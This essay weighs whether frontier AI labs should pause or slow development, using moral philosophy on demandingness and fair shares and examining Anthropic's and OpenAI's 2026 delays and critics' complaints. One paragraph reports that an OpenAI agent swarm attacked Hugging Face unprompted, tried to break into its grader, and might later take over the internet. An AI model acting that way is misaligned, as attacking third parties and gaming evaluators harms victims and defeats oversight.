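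Whether one lab's pause would persuade its rivals to pause depends on why they are racing. Axios calls their situation a prisoner's dilemma. In the standard version, each side does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, so a side that pauses alone gets exploited. But the labs may be in a different situation. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, describes a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The race can take several forms, depending on factors such as the gap between the players and the prize for winning. In the form called Trust, both players would rather pause, but each is afraid that the other won't. A pause that both could see might remove that fear. In another form, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it.

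According to the column, Subversion ends when the laggard comes to see catastrophe as worse, but restricting the laggard's chip supply doesn't end it. If that is right, a lab that paused should also publish the evidence that alarmed it, because that evidence might do more than the pause to change a rival's mind.

The chance of persuading anyone doesn't need to be high, but it can't be negligible. In the chief executive's example, the pause raised the risk by 3 points. Suppose it might also set off a slowdown across the industry that would cut the risk by 20 points. A 5 per cent chance of that would lower the expected risk by only 1 point, which is less than the pause added. The chance would have to be above 15 per cent for the pause to be worthwhile.

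Altman's quick agreement about evaluators is weak evidence for a figure that high, because letting in some outside researchers is a much smaller concession than stopping work. Karnofsky expects rivals to treat a pause as an opportunity. Governments might not respond either. The New Indian Express reports that within 72 hours of Amodei's September essay, President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax". But later that month, the White House published an accord that, according to Amodei, encouraged the whole industry to take steps similar to his evaluator pledge.

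A pause also can't persuade anyone who can't tell it is happening. The column points out that a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Satellites can't count training runs the way they counted missiles during the Cold War. Anthropic said in June that a joint pause would need a credible way for companies to prove they had slowed down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. A lab hoping to persuade others by pausing alone needs the same kind of proof.

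### Refusing to take part

Some critics say a company shouldn't build a technology if doing so seriously endangers people who never agreed to the risk, even if a rival will build it. On this view, Williams's chemist George may turn down the weapons job. In the model, someone who refuses on principle gives full weight to *a*, the harm they would do themselves, and little or none to *b*, the harm others would choose to do.

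The obvious reply is that people killed in a catastrophe are no better off if somebody else caused it. Defenders of refusal can answer that a person who must always do whatever produces the best result has no protection against blackmail, since anyone could oblige them to do something terrible by threatening to do something slightly worse.

Anthropic has less room than George to choose between these positions. It justifies its existence by claiming that it makes overall risk lower than it would be without the company, so it has already agreed to be judged by that comparison. A critic who rejects this justification can say that the company should never have started.

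In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025), the commentator Liron Shapira accepted that people at Anthropic are sincerely worried, but objected that "if they're building AI, that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". His argument is about consequences, though it sounds like refusal. If he is right, a safety-motivated lab adds to the risk just by taking part, because it reassures everyone else. Rob Miles, who was debating him, replied that Anthropic was well placed to deal with the safety problem, but agreed that it would be better if nobody were working towards superintelligence. Neither man estimated how much reassurance Anthropic provides. The effect may be small, because investors and engineers had plenty of other reasons to join the industry.

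Amodei has promised to stop if he no longer thinks AI can be built safely. The promise has no condition about rivals, so he accepts one case for stopping whatever other labs do. This is consistent with the model. If nobody can build AI safely, a careful lab in the lead is no protection, so *b* falls towards zero and only the lab's own contribution remains. But thezvi sees no explanation of why Amodei expects the company to find this out in time, or to stop if it did. The promise would mean more if Anthropic said what evidence would convince it that AI can't be built safely.

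### Pacing instead of pausing

Amodei wrote in September that two things had convinced him the industry must slow down. First, AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to, and had tried to break into the program grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet.

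His answer was "pacing", in which companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe and let outsiders confirm it. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. The first was the only step Anthropic committed to taking alone. He thought the second would need government support, partly because some agreements between competitors may be illegal.

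The November essay turned this into proposals for a law. Amodei wants Congress to make frontier companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new model to help build the next one, to give people time to study it. WPXI reports that he would also block the training or release of models that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Anthropic applied a similar rule to itself until February. A law would make American rivals stop too, which removes much of *b*. It wouldn't bind Chinese companies, but Amodei believes the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

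So a lab can consistently call for a law to slow everyone down while arguing that a long pause by one company would backfire. The weakness of this position is that a lab can hold it indefinitely without slowing down. Anthropic earlier offered to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical essay by a software developer, calls this "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". A lab that makes its restraint depend on a law or an agreement should be able to say what it will do if neither arrives.

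### What the labs did alone in 2026

During 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their work without waiting for an agreement. In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. Altman wrote that month that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company said the pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards. OpenAI also postponed its stock market listing while the safety work continued.

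Anthropic had already held back Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, from February to June. Amodei later estimated that this had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches. Anthropic delayed only the release of a finished model, so its researchers could keep working.

In the 30 November announcement, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of security and alignment for its next generation of models than it had at the time. The company therefore postponed the start of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

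Anthropic was also moving staff from making models more capable to making them safer. Dozens had moved by the time of the essay, and more than 100 others were to follow, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). These reassignments matter as much as the six weeks because they affect what the company does with the time. UA.News also reports that Amodei says in a footnote that smaller-scale research was continuing and would make up for part of the delay, but by no means all of it.

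The company also adopted what Lotz (2026) describes as an experimental waiting period in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making later models more capable, though safety work is exempt. This is less than a quarter of the shortest wait that Amodei wants Congress to impose on everyone, so Anthropic is doing alone a small part of what it thinks the whole industry should do.

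### Can anyone tell that Anthropic slowed down?

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the training begin. The company alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and was using the time and computing power to refine them, as it might have done anyway.

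The best evidence that the delay is real predates the essay. On 26 October, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to improve protection against theft. Tech Trenches sees this as a sign of opportunism, because Anthropic presented the same delay first as a business risk and later as leadership. But the author also accepts that the schedule changed in some way, since a company can get into legal trouble for a false statement in a prospectus. Another commenter on the LessWrong post thought that an employee would expose a fake delay. These are reasons to believe that Anthropic postponed the run, but they can't show that it would have been ready to start in November.

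Sceptics also point out that Anthropic kept releasing models. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Dianne Penn, who runs product management for its research, told CNBC that "we called for pacing, not pausing". She has a point, because Amodei had said that pacing wouldn't mean halting training or technical progress. Anthropic had also already trained the models it released, so it could still have postponed the next one. By 30 November it was also holding back general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. But because of the earlier releases, customers had hardly noticed a slowdown by then. If postponing the run hurts Anthropic, it will do so when the next model is late.

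Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day the essay came out, so investors didn't seem worried. Tech Trenches warns that the rise is weak evidence, because an index provider was adding the stock to its indexes that day and some funds had to buy it.

The 14-day wait is even harder to check than the training delay. Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work, and Tech Trenches finds no sign that anyone will log which jobs use a new model during the wait. A lab that wanted outsiders to believe it was following the rule could keep such a log and have the evaluators who already have access examine it.

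### From six weeks to a year

The events of 2026 show that a lab can slow down even if others don't. They are also evidence that slowing down alone isn't always pointless, since both companies judged it worthwhile. But the companies were judging short delays, and the added risk from rivals doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to the length of a pause.

If a lab with a three-month (13-week) lead delays for six weeks, it loses about half its lead but is still in front when it resumes. A second six-week delay leaves it about a week ahead. A year-long pause would instead put it nine months behind its nearest rival, if everyone else kept the same pace. By Amodei's estimate of the gap with China, a year is also long enough for Chinese companies to reach the point where the lab stopped. So *b* could be close to zero for a six-week delay and large for a year-long one.

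This arithmetic probably overstates the danger of a long pause. Followers can often catch up by copying the leader, for example by training their models on its outputs, but a leader that has stopped gives them nothing new to copy. They might slow down once they reach the point where it stopped, but no frontier lab has stopped for long enough for anyone to know.

A short delay matters more when progress is faster. METR, which spent nearly three months examining Anthropic's data, estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Six weeks of progress at the new rate would have taken about 12 weeks at the old one, or anywhere from 8 to 18 across METR's range. If rivals have sped up as much, a lab that stops now falls behind faster than it would have a year ago, but it also avoids more unexamined progress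 in each week it waits.

Anthropic can extend its delay a few weeks at a time and watch what its rivals do, rather than choosing between six weeks and a year in advance. This would replace some of the guesswork about *b* with evidence. Critics can reasonably ask it to say before January what results it needs to begin training, and to let an outside evaluator confirm when it starts. A defender who still thinks a longer delay would backfire should then be able to say how long is too long and which rival would benefit.

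## Does the demand ask too much?

A lab may be able to do what its critics ask, and may accept that it would help, but still object that it requires too great a sacrifice. Philosophers developed this demandingness objection in arguments about charity, where donors did nothing to cause the suffering they relieve. A lab's position is different because it is a company rather than a person, and it is building a technology it calls dangerous.

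### How much strangers can ask of us

By late 1971, war, poverty and a cyclone had turned at least nine million people in East Bengal into refugees. Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, argued that people in rich countries were wrong to give as little as they did. He started from the harmless-sounding principle that we ought to prevent something bad if we can do so without "sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance". Someone who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond, for example, should wade in, because muddy clothes are insignificant compared with a life. Singer added that it makes no difference whether the person in need is ten yards or ten thousand miles away, or whether other people could help too.

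If Singer is right, well-off people should keep giving until another gift would cause them as much suffering as it relieved in Bengal. He also offered a moderate version of the principle, under which people may stop once they would have to give up anything morally significant, but he saw no good reason to prefer it. Most people regard giving on this scale as supererogatory, meaning good to do but not wrong to omit. Singer accepted that some acts may be supererogatory, but he denied that this was true of giving to the refugees instead of buying new clothes to look well dressed.

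Bernard Williams, who invented the chemist George, was attacking consequentialism, the view that the right act is always the one with the best results overall. He objected that it requires people to treat the projects that define their lives as no more important than anyone else's, which threatens their integrity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that George's case isn't only about demandingness, because George surely thinks that taking the weapons job would be wrong as well as unpleasant. Williams was also defending a man who wanted to stay out of dangerous work, so his argument doesn't obviously help someone who took the job and now finds the precautions burdensome.

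In 1982 Samuel Scheffler proposed a permission to do less than the best. He argued that people have their own point of view as well as an impartial one, so they may give their own good extra weight, perhaps up to ten times as much as other people's. If M is the extra weight, someone may decline to help whenever:

M × cost to the agent > benefit to others

When M is 10, I may keep one unit of good for myself if giving it up would bring others nine units, but not if it would bring them eleven. Giving it up in the first case would be supererogatory.

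### What the people who go without could say

Shelly Kagan defends demanding morality by arguing that everyone recognises at least some duty to promote the good, and that nobody has justified a permission to ignore it when fulfilling it is burdensome. If people rarely live up to such a duty, he thinks the fault is theirs. His opponents can answer that the permission is plausible enough without a deeper justification.

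Kagan also found a flaw in Scheffler's formula, which doesn't distinguish between harming people and failing to help them. If I may let a stranger lose nine units of good to save one of my own, the same formula lets me take nine units from the stranger to gain one. Ordinary morality forbids that, even when obeying means a large sacrifice. For example, I may not kill a rich uncle for a huge inheritance. So anyone who wants to keep Scheffler's permission to favor their own interests needs a separate duty not to harm people, and has to explain why the agent's sacrifice excuses a failure to help but not a murder.

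In *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection*, Sobel (2007) imagines two people, Joe and Sally. Joe has two healthy kidneys and could live a decent but reduced life with one. Sally will die unless she gets one of his. Most people think that requiring Joe to give up a kidney is too demanding. But Sally could complain that a morality that lets Joe refuse is too demanding on her, since it leaves her with a much larger burden. To dismiss her complaint, a defender of Joe has to assume that the burdens morality requires someone to bear matter more than the burdens it allows to fall on someone else. A consequentialist rejects that assumption, so the size of Joe's sacrifice can't by itself refute consequentialism.

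The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry answers that only Joe's burdens are relevant, because he has the duty. This explains what the objection means, but Sally could still ask why his burdens should get special treatment. In *Understanding the Demandingness Objection*, Sobel stands by his earlier paper and argues that the objection can't succeed until someone explains which burdens count as especially demanding.

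Sobel hasn't shown that Joe must give up his kidney. People may have good reasons to think that our bodies are ours to keep, and those reasons would directly justify Joe's refusal. But a company that complains about the price of a precaution also needs a reason beyond the price. If it says that a safeguard would cost $1 billion, the people the company endangers can reply that they would lose more without it.

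### Careless rivals and fair shares

A precaution may be expensive for a lab mainly because its rivals won't take it. Murphy (2000) offers an argument in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* that seems to suit this complaint. He thinks the trouble with a principle like Singer's is that it unfairly requires people who do their part to make up for those who don't, rather than the size of the sacrifice. On his view, my duty to help others never requires more of me than it would if everyone else were doing their part.

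Singer had already considered a simple version of this idea, that nobody has to give more than £5 because the refugees would have enough if everyone in circumstances like his gave that much. He replied that most people weren't going to give £5, so someone who gave more would prevent suffering that would otherwise continue. Critics of Murphy make a similar point with a smaller example. Two people could save a third person's life for $20 between them, but one refuses to pay his $10. Murphy's principle doesn't require the other to pay the full $20, which seems wrong when saving a life costs so little. *fair shares and others responsibilities* (2008) argues that the people left in need also suffer because of others' failures, and suffer far more than someone who pays a little extra.

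Even if Murphy is right, his principle still requires a lab to do its own share when its rivals don't do theirs. If five labs ought to fund a shared safety institute that costs $500 million a year, and two refuse, Murphy would let the other three pay $100 million each instead of about $167 million, but he wouldn't let them pay nothing.

A lab could argue, more cleverly, that competition excuses it from some precautions. A precaution might cost it 2 per cent of its revenue if every lab took it, but 10 per cent if it acted alone and lost customers to cheaper rivals. If the lab's duty can't cost it more than it would if every lab complied, the lab seems to owe only 2 per cent, and may skip the precaution until the others take it. But it would still have to spend up to 2 per cent on any cheaper precautions available.

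The argument also works only if the precaution is a kind of help, because Murphy's principle concerns beneficence, the duty to make other people better off. A factory must stop poisoning a river even if its competitors poison it too and would undercut it, because it is responsible for its own waste. Similarly, if a lab's model could help someone make a weapon, the lab isn't taking on its rivals' burden by adding safeguards to that model.

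### Can a company claim a life of its own?

Scheffler's permission depends on people having a personal point of view. Other philosophers defend similar permissions by arguing that our bodies and time wouldn't be ours if we had to give them up whenever strangers would benefit slightly more, or that we would become mere tools for producing good. These are reasons for protecting people. A company has a purpose, but it has no well-being apart from that of its owners and staff, and using it as a tool does it no injustice.

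A frontier lab chose to enter a business it considered dangerous and can choose how quickly to proceed, whereas the passer-by in Singer's pond example did not put the child in danger. Most of the people exposed to the lab's danger never agreed to it. If the lab has promised to take a precaution, it has a further duty, which remains even if the precaution turns out to be expensive. Someone who promises to help a friend move can't back out just because they would rather go to the beach.

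The best opposing argument is that companies consist of people who have lives. In a long pause, engineers could lose their jobs and investors could lose some of their savings. These losses matter to different degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a version of Scheffler's idea in which larger personal sacrifices get disproportionately greater weight. Someone might be free to avoid a headache only if the benefit to others is less than five times as great as the sacrifice, but free to keep their legs if the benefit is less than twenty or thirty times as great. A $1 billion loss spread evenly over a million shareholders is $1,000 each, which is closer to the headache. An engineer who loses her job and has to leave the country has a stronger claim.

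But her claim doesn't show that the lab should carry on. The lab could pay her during the pause, or move her to safety work, as Anthropic did with some of its staff in 2026. Investors have a weaker complaint, because they bought shares hoping for profit and knew they might lose money. They can also sell their shares, but people exposed to the risk of a catastrophe can't opt out of it.

Defenders of a lab may add that it will do less good if it loses its position at the frontier. This could be true, but the loss would fall on outsiders, as with a delay to new medicines, and not on the lab. A lab could try to claim a personal loss by saying that safety is its life's work, as chemistry might be George's. But if the work is to reduce risk, it can't justify a course of action that increases risk, just as a surgeon's devotion to medicine doesn't entitle her to keep operating while she has an infectious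 disease.

A company can't claim a personal prerogative, meaning permission to give its own interests extra weight, but its staff and investors can claim modest ones. If a lab gives their losses more than ordinary weight, it should say whose losses they are and why it can't compensate those people.

### Helping people and endangering them

The demandingness objection is usually about duties to help. Some demands on labs are of this kind, such as requests to fund independent research or to give rivals a safety technique for free. A lab that has already helped a lot may reasonably decline to do more. Philosophers discuss this by imagining a long row of ponds, each with a drowning child in it. Many think that after enough rescues a person may stop, or at least that each further rescue must be easier or more valuable to be required. By the same reasoning, someone who has passed up many earlier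 chances to help has a weaker excuse for refusing the next one.

But critics more often ask labs to avoid endangering people, for example by holding back a model until its safeguards work. Past sacrifices don't exempt a lab from this, just as stopping at ten red lights doesn't entitle a driver to run the eleventh. Calling the money spent on such safeguards generosity is also misleading, because the safeguards prevent harm that the lab itself could cause.

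A safety-motivated lab might answer that it makes the world safer overall, so it should be judged as a rescuer. An ambulance driver also saves lives, but she still has to look out for pedestrians. She may sometimes run a red light for the patient's sake, but not to protect the ambulance company's revenue. If a lab wants the same latitude, it needs evidence that the risk it imposes brings a larger benefit to other people.

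The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry sets out three views philosophers hold on whether the sacrifice a duty requires can ever excuse harming someone. The first is that such sacrifices count against every duty, although the duty not to harm is harder to outweigh. Suppose that killing an innocent person would be acceptable only if it saved at least 100 others. If my own life counts extra for me, perhaps the killing would have to save only 90 people when I am one of them. The second view is that sacrifices never count against a duty not to kill. The third view is that they count in some cases, such as self-defence against someone who is falling towards you through no fault of their own, but not when you would be using the victim as a means. People who hold the second or third view have to explain why a sacrifice that excuses someone from helping doesn't excuse them from every duty.

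Labs create risks of harm, usually without intending any harm, and a complete ban on creating such risks would be absurd. Everyone who drives to work slightly endangers other people. We allow it because the risk is small, driving is useful, and most of the people at risk also benefit from roads. But a £60 taxi fare doesn't justify driving home drunk. So a lab may cite the burden of a precaution, even one that protects people from its own models, but it has to compare that burden with the size of the risk.

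### "Per unit of business pain"

Holden Karnofsky proposes a way to make this comparison in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thinks safety policies should aim for the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain". He says he doesn't value business goals for their own sake, so he isn't claiming a prerogative for Anthropic. He argues that burdensome rules with modest benefits end up making people less safe. They take up the time of safety-minded staff who have more important things to do. Employees who think a rule is unreasonable may follow its letter and ignore its purpose. And if a policy is too burdensome, people may turn against safety measures in general.

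In a footnote he adds that if a company gave business needs almost no weight, it wouldn't stay competitive and other developers wouldn't adopt its practices. He also expects governments to find it much easier to require things that companies already do. These are good reasons to care about cost. If a cheap precaution cuts the risk by one percentage point at each of five labs, it may achieve more than an expensive one that cuts the risk by three points at a single lab.

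Henry Sidgwick and J. O. Urmson raised a general form of the backlash worry, arguing that if a moral code asks for too much, people will stop obeying it altogether. Singer gave two answers that also apply to AI labs. First, what people consider realistic depends on what others around them do. A proposal that everyone should give away half their income sounds absurd where a rich person who gives 5 per cent counts as very generous, but it might sound stingy in a society with higher standards. Similarly, if a leading lab makes a large sacrifice, it may change what people expect of other labs. Second, the backlash argument is about what to require of other people, and doesn't settle what we ought to do ourselves. Critics who fear a backlash might sensibly ask a lab for less, but the lab could still have a duty to do more.

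A lab can use Karnofsky's ratio to rank precautions, but not to tell when it has taken enough of them. It could choose the least burdensome measures, get an excellent ratio and stop while its models were still very dangerous. The ratio also works badly when precautions are effective only in combination. If a thief can get in through any of three doors, locking one achieves almost nothing, so each lock has a poor ratio by itself even though all three together would keep the thief out. Karnofsky openly assumes that the choice isn't between dramatically better safety measures and almost certain disaster, so he expects small improvements to be worth having. Someone who rejects that assumption will find his method much less attractive.

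The ratio also doesn't show who suffers the pain and who runs the risk. Even *A Defense of Risk Cost Benefit Analysis* describes the result of a conventional analysis as only one major consideration in a decision, and adds that no economist or policymaker seems ever to have wanted it to be the only one. Karnofsky accepts exceptions to his own approach too. He writes that things might be different if there were strong political support for slowing AI down as much as necessary. He also thinks a lone pause could become the right choice, for reasons that need not be purely about consequences, and he has a private document describing when it would. Publishing it would help readers see how much business pain he thinks a lab should accept.

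### Three demands and two estimates of the risk

A hypothetical lab has annual revenue of $50 billion. Its critics want outsiders to test each model before release, much tighter security for the model weights, and a six-month pause in training. Two advisers agree about the costs of these measures but disagree about the danger. The optimist thinks nearly all the risk comes from misuse that testers would catch. The pessimist worries more about theft by states, and about models that pursue their own goals in ways testers would miss. Each adviser estimates how many percentage points each measure would take off the chance of a catastrophe, after allowing for how rivals would respond.

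| Demand | Cost (share of revenue) | Optimist: risk reduction | Optimist: reduction per 1% of revenue | Pessimist: risk reduction | Pessimist: reduction per 1% of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | 1% | 0.1 points | 0.1 | 0.1 points | 0.1 |
| Tighter security | 8% | 0.08 points | 0.01 | 1.2 points | 0.15 |
| Six-month pause | 30% | 0.06 points | 0.002 | 6 points | 0.2 |

The optimist ranks testing first and the pause last by Karnofsky's ratio, while the pessimist ranks them in the opposite order. They agree completely about the burdens and effects of testing, but their rankings differ because they disagree about where the danger comes from. If the optimist decided that every risk was ten times larger, the order would stay the same, though more of the measures might be worth taking.

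To find out which ones are, the lab has to put a value on avoiding a catastrophe. Suppose again that a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage, so that reducing its probability by one percentage point is worth $10 billion. On the optimist's figures, testing costs $500 million and brings a benefit of $1 billion, so the lab should do it. Security costs $4 billion for a benefit of $800 million, and the pause costs $15 billion for a benefit of $600 million. Neither passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, although the lab might still have to provide the security under a test of gross disproportion. On the pessimist's figures, the benefits of security and the pause are $12 billion and $60 billion, so all three demands pass.

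The optimist's answer also depends on the size of the catastrophe. If the damage would be $100 trillion, each percentage point of risk removed is worth $1 trillion, and even the optimist's pause brings $60 billion in benefits at a cost of $15 billion. Someone who thinks AI could kill most of humanity should therefore be slow to reject a pause because of its cost, even if they think it would reduce the risk very little.

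A lab can avoid this conclusion by deciding in advance how much it is willing to spend. With a limit of 10 per cent of revenue, it could afford the testing and the security, which the pessimist thinks would together reduce the risk by 1.3 points, but not the pause, which she thinks would reduce it by 6. The lab would have ruled out the pause before anyone looked at the risk, so it would need to defend the limit itself. One way to test the limit is to compare it with the lab's other spending. Singer made this kind of comparison for the British government, which had given the refugees less than £15 million and expected to spend £440 million on developing Concorde, a supersonic airliner.

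The table also shows that the lab's obligations depend heavily on whether a company can claim Scheffler's permission. If the lab could give its own costs ten times their normal weight, the three measures would count as costing $5 billion, $40 billion and $150 billion. On the pessimist's figures, with damage of $1 trillion, their benefits are $1 billion, $12 billion and $60 billion. The lab could then refuse all three, including a pause that it believed would make a catastrophe 6 percentage points less likely.

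## Is the critic really asking for perfection?

Defenders who accept that a lab could do what a critic asks, and could afford it, sometimes reply that no company is perfect. They are accusing the critic of the nirvana fallacy, which the economist Harold Demsetz named in 1969. Many complaints about AI labs don't fit the kind of argument he was attacking.

### What Demsetz objected to

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow argued that free markets would spend too little on invention, because inventors can't fully insure themselves against failure and other people can often use a new idea without paying for it. He concluded that the government, or some other body that doesn't depend on profit, should pay for more research. Demsetz replied in *Information and Efficiency: Another Viewpoint* (1969) that Arrow had faulted real markets for falling short of an ideal without asking whether a real government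 would do better.

Demsetz complained that economists often presented the choice as one "between an ideal norm and an existing 'imperfect' institutional arrangement". He wanted them to compare one real arrangement with another. He also described three mistakes that lead people to use an ideal as the standard. They assume without checking that an alternative would work better, they treat an unavoidable cost as a defect, or they imagine that people could be different. A critic of an AI lab would make the first mistake by noticing gaps in its safety testing and concluding that a government agency should take over, without asking what the agency would miss.

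A critic can say that something falls short of an ideal without committing a fallacy. A doctor, for example, may tell a patient that a drug cures only half the people who take it. She would commit the nirvana fallacy if she withheld the drug for that reason when nothing better existed. If another drug cured 70 per cent, she would be right to prefer it, and it would be silly to accuse her of wanting a perfect drug.

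Defenders of a lab can make a closely related mistake, the perfect solution fallacy, when they reject a remedy because it would solve only part of the problem. People used to argue against seat belts because passengers would still die in crashes. A lab makes the same mistake if it refuses to let outsiders test its models because they would miss some dangers.

### Replacing a demand with an ideal

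Suppose a critic asks a lab to publish the rules for dismissing its chief executive. A defender answers that the critic wants a company free of commercial pressure, that no such company exists, and that the critic should be more realistic. This might all be true of the critic's wider hopes, but the lab could still publish the rules right away. Commercial pressure doesn't excuse it from doing so, just as a hospital's inability to prevent every infection doesn't excuse surgeons from washing their hands.

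In November 2025, Mikhail Samin posted a long attack on Anthropic to LessWrong. He argued that its leaders had misled employees, investors and politicians, and that people shouldn't trust the company unless its governance changed. He asked employees to consider whether to stop making models more capable, or else press for stronger governance.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, the Anthropic employee who had answered Stein-Perlman's list the year before, wrote that he was tired of these threads. He didn't want to debate whether humanity "should" be facing such high risks from AI, because "obviously we're not in such an ideal world". Samin replied that he had written about whether Anthropic was trustworthy, which was a different question. He could imagine a case for working there on more capable models if its leaders were honest about what they were doing.

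Hatfield-Dodds also made points that did answer Samin's post. He said that some of Samin's sources had lied about Anthropic before, that he knew of private information (which readers couldn't check) that counted against Samin's claims, and that he accepted some of the facts but not Samin's interpretation of them. His remark about an ideal world didn't answer the post, because a company doesn't need an ideal world to describe its own contracts accurately.

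An OpenAI employee, whose employer is clear from their later comments, joined in to say they were glad Anthropic existed. They didn't want OpenAI to have a monopoly, and they admired some of Anthropic's safety research. They wrote, "No company is perfect, we all make mistakes, which we should be criticized for." But they thought many critiques of both companies rested on "unrealistic and naive world views".

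This claim is milder than it looks when people quote only the end of it. The author accepted that critics should point out mistakes, and objected to many critiques rather than all of them, but didn't say which ones. A reader therefore can't tell whether the remark applied to any particular complaint in the post. The author later added that the leaders of every AI company had changed their minds as the field developed, and that OpenAI had once expected never to have more than 200 employees. That is a reasonable answer to a complaint that a company's plans have changed, but not to a complaint that the company hid something.

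### Five complaints and what would have satisfied them

Samin's complaints are easier to assess one at a time. The simplest concerns severance agreements. Anthropic had asked some departing employees to promise not to criticise the company or reveal that they had made this promise. OpenAI had similar agreements and abandoned them in May 2024 after they became public. In July Oliver Habryka wrote that Anthropic had them too. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that the company had recognised that using them routinely conflicted with its mission. He said it was removing the terms and wouldn't enforce the old ones against anyone who raised safety concerns.

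McCandlish also wrote that people who had signed were free to say so, and regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about this. Habryka objected that the wording he had seen clearly forbade signers from saying so. Neel Nanda, a researcher who had signed one, confirmed that his agreement explicitly barred him from discussing its existence, although Anthropic had since released him from it. The company fixed the problem, but two people with direct knowledge of the agreements disputed how it had described the problem.

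Samin also doubted that anyone could overrule Anthropic's management. The Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints some of the company's directors, but Anthropic hadn't published its agreement with investors, so outsiders couldn't tell whether those directors had the power to dismiss the chief executive. He also found no evidence that one of them, Reed Hastings, cared much about catastrophic risks from AI. In another thread, a commenter defended the arrangement against earlier criticism. The commenter wrote that although all directors have the same legal duties, the trust's appointees probably have a very different financial stake from the chief executive's. That difference is a reason to expect some independence, but it doesn't show what the directors could do with it.

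OpenAI's board had the power to dismiss Sam Altman and used it in November 2023, but he was back within days after staff and investors objected. The case shows why a board's formal powers are worth asking about, and also why the answer wouldn't settle much. A critic who asks to read the document that sets out the powers of Anthropic's directors is asking for much less than a guarantee that they would prevail in a crisis, which no document can provide.

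The third complaint is about what Amodei told people in private. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, got the impression from talking to him that Anthropic had committed not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. In March 2024 the company released Claude 3 Opus and said it was pushing the boundaries of what AI could do. Some employees later told another LessWrong user that there had never been an explicit commitment, and that staying behind the frontier might have been a general aim at the time. Nobody outside those conversations can establish what Amodei said. But Samin asked only that Anthropic say openly whether its policy had changed and, if it hadn't, how its releases were consistent with it.

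Fourth, Anthropic promised in October 2023 to define the tests for each safety level before it trained models at the level below. It removed this promise a year later and, according to Samin, didn't mention the removal until the following version. When someone claimed elsewhere that the company had left its ASL-4 thresholds undefined, Hubinger called this false, pointing out that the policy then in force specified two of them and that Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4 against both before releasing it. This is a good answer to the claim that the thresholds didn't exist, but it doesn't address the complaint that Anthropic removed its promise without announcing it.

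The last of the five is about SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and follow them. Samin accused Anthropic of weakening the bill and trying to kill it, and complained that the company never formally supported it even after winning most of the changes it wanted. Amodei had written to the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but had not asked him to sign it. The governor vetoed it. A defender in the comments denied that Anthropic had tried to kill the bill, and said the company had wanted to replace a strong bill that couldn't pass with a weaker one that could.

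| Complaint | What would have satisfied it | Had another lab done it? | Did Anthropic do it later? | Had Anthropic promised it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret severance terms | Drop them and release those who had signed | Yes, OpenAI dropped similar terms two months earlier | Yes | No, but it said they conflicted with its mission |
| Powers of the trust's directors | Publish the agreement with investors | In part, since OpenAI's board was known to have the power to dismiss its chief executive | Not by the time of the post | No |
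| Pushing the frontier | Say whether the policy had changed | No close equivalent | In part, since Amodei wrote in 2026 that leading speeds up the field | Disputed |
| Tests for ASL-4 | Define them on time, or announce the change | Yes, OpenAI set out its risk levels in advance | Yes for the thresholds, after the promise had gone | Yes |
| SB 1047 | Formally support the amended bill | In part, since Elon Musk, who ran xAI, backed it publicly | It endorsed a lighter bill, SB 53, in 2025 | No, but Amodei had asked the Senate for mandatory testing |

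None of the entries in the second column describes a perfect company. The charge of perfectionism is weakest against the complaint about severance terms, because a direct competitor had already done what the critics wanted and Anthropic then did it too. The complaint about ASL-4 tests is based on Anthropic's own promise, and even if the company later found that it couldn't keep that promise, it could have announced the change straight away.

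The table can't show that Anthropic should have done everything in it. Musk's support for SB 1047 proves that the head of an AI company could support the bill, but Anthropic may have honestly thought that it would do harm or had no chance of passing. Investors may also have had a legitimate interest in keeping their agreement private. Those would be reasons to disagree about what the company should have done, and a defender has to argue for them rather than just say that nobody is perfect.

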